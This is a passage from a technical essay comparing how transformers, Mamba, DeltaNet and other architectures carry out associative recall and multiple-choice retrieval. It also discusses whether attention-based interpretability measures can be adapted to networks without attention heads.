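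The table shows the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for networks of width 256. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

| Network | Original | Corrupted | Restored at first key | Restored at value | Restored at final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
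| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The transformer and Based use induction across two layers, while Mamba and DeltaNet retrieve the answer within the first layer. As expected, Mamba learned the task equally well with a single layer, but the transformer did not. The same test works for all of these networks because it uses only the internal vectors at each position, not attention weights.

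Arora and colleagues then found that Mamba failed to learn the task at all when they shortened the convolution so that it no longer reached the previous token. In nine of the ten trained networks with reasonable performance, the first layer's convolution carried the key's identity to the next key rather than to its value. In the example, the link between "C" and "3" would be at "F". Mamba therefore also associates before it retrieves, but it does both within one layer.

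A pattern score would probably miss this. The usual prefix-matching score checks the token after the earlier match, which is "3". If the state update instead reads the stored pair from "F", a network that solves the task could score close to zero.

The mechanism also depends on the task, so the architecture alone doesn't determine which pattern to look for. Arora and colleagues designed a version of the task in which a key and its value needn't be adjacent, as with "John" and "chicken" in "John decided to have chicken". Mamba could learn this version without its convolution, and it then used induction across two layers, like the transformer.

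### The same approach in large language models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, applied causal tests to pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, starting with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a letter. In the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, they found two heads that work together. A "gather" head collects each answer option into the last token of its line, and an "aggregate" head in the next layer picks out the correct option.

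When cut down to its first 16 layers plus these two heads in the next two layers, the model still scored 66%. Removing either head reduced its score to about 25%, the same as guessing.

They found the same two steps in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba design, and in Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2. They then restricted the selected heads' implicit matrices so that gather heads could read only within one answer option and aggregate heads could read only the final token of each option. Accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that these connections are enough for the task.

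Llamba is weaker evidence than Falcon-Mamba that different architectures arrive at the same solution, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama. Its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's.

The state space models aggregated information less efficiently than Llama. A cut-down Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to keep 86%. The state space models' implicit attention was also smoother and spread to neighbouring tokens. When Bick and colleagues replaced one Mamba-2 head in a version of Llamba with the matching attention head from Llama, the score rose from 33% to 44%. Replacing a second head raised it to 50%.

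Bick and colleagues think their results conflict with those of Arora and colleagues because the latter used shallow models and synthetic tasks. But both groups found a step that links information and a step that retrieves it, and they disagree mainly about where in the network these steps occur. Both groups studied trained models, so their results don't show when during training these mechanisms appear.

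### When the mixing is fixed

The hidden table in the linear-map task provides a correct pattern for any architecture. Baherwani and colleagues used it to compare a transformer with an MLP-Mixer. With three relevant bits out of 16, the MLP-Mixer learned the task completely and about ten times faster than the transformer. With 32 bits, it still made progress while the transformer stayed on the initial plateau.

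The paper describes the MLP-Mixer as better at learning the correct pattern, based on its loss. It compares the transformer's attention with the table but doesn't do the same for the MLP-Mixer's mixing parameters. A low loss implies that the network uses the right bits, because the answer can't be predicted without them. A direct comparison would show whether the mixing step selects only those bits or later parts of the network remove the others.

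Fixed mixing suits this task because the relevant positions never change. But the transformer did better than the MLP-Mixer on the cellular-automaton task, probably because attention can represent "the three cells just above" as one rule, while an MLP-Mixer has to learn the right positions separately for each cell.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried Mamba, RWKV, Gated DeltaNet, xLSTM and a linear recurrent network. All did worse than the transformer on both tasks. On the 16-bit task with three relevant bits, none made real progress.

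### Is it worth adapting the measures?

The main argument for adapting the measures is that an implicit matrix describes a real part of the computation. It reproduces the output of Mamba's state update exactly, and Bick and colleagues restricted it and correctly predicted which abilities the model would keep. A shared measure would also make it easier to compare how different networks learn the same task.

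There is also evidence that a more complete table of token contributions works better. In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) trained small Mamba networks to repeat a string of 50 tokens, so the positions each output should depend on were known. They compared the implicit attention matrix with a method that follows each token through the convolution, state update, gate and output matrix, and measures the length of its contribution to the output. The results table shows average precision, which is 1 if every correct pair of positions ranks above every incorrect one.

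| Method | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention matrix | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Length of each token's contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 |

The lengths of the contributions are never negative, so they can be normalised without an arbitrary rule for signs, but they don't show whether a contribution adds to the others or cancels them. The decomposition is also approximate, because the layer applies a nonlinear function after the convolution. When Pitorro and Treviso removed this function from a 370-million-parameter model and continued its training, the decomposition became exact, with almost no loss in translation quality.

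The test counted three neighbouring diagonals as correct. This tolerance is reasonable for a network whose convolution shifts information by a token or two, but a good score doesn't establish exactly which position the network reads from.

Every measure adapted to a network without heads depends on decisions that softmax attention doesn't require. Researchers have to choose what units to compare, how to treat signs and how much of the layer to include, and each choice can change the shape of a training curve. The adapted measures can also require much more computation. A transformer computes its attention weights anyway, but Mamba never forms its implicit matrices, because its design avoids comparing all pairs of positions. Forming them for a single sequence of 1,024 tokens would produce about 269 million entries per layer with 512 channels. Measures that need no heads, such as the local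 learning coefficient and spectral entropy, don't have to be redefined for these networks.

An adapted measure would therefore need its own validation. As a basic check, it should agree with the original measure on softmax attention. Entropy computed from the absolute values of the weights passes this check, but entropy computed after subtracting the smallest weight from all of them fails. The measure should also recover a known pattern, and removing the connections it ranks highest should harm the network's performance more than removing the same number of others. To be useful as a training diagnostic, it would have to differ between networks that learn the task and networks that only memorise, over several seeds and with all choices fixed beforehand.

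Associative recall is a better starting point than Verma's Mamba runs, even though the outcomes of those runs are known. Each convolution in Verma's network spans four tokens. If the input is the same "a b =" that the transformers received, the convolution alone can carry both numbers to the "=" position, and the implicit matrix of the state update might show very little. Mamba also learns associative recall, but the sequences are much longer, and interventions by Arora and colleagues have already located where the network stores each pair.
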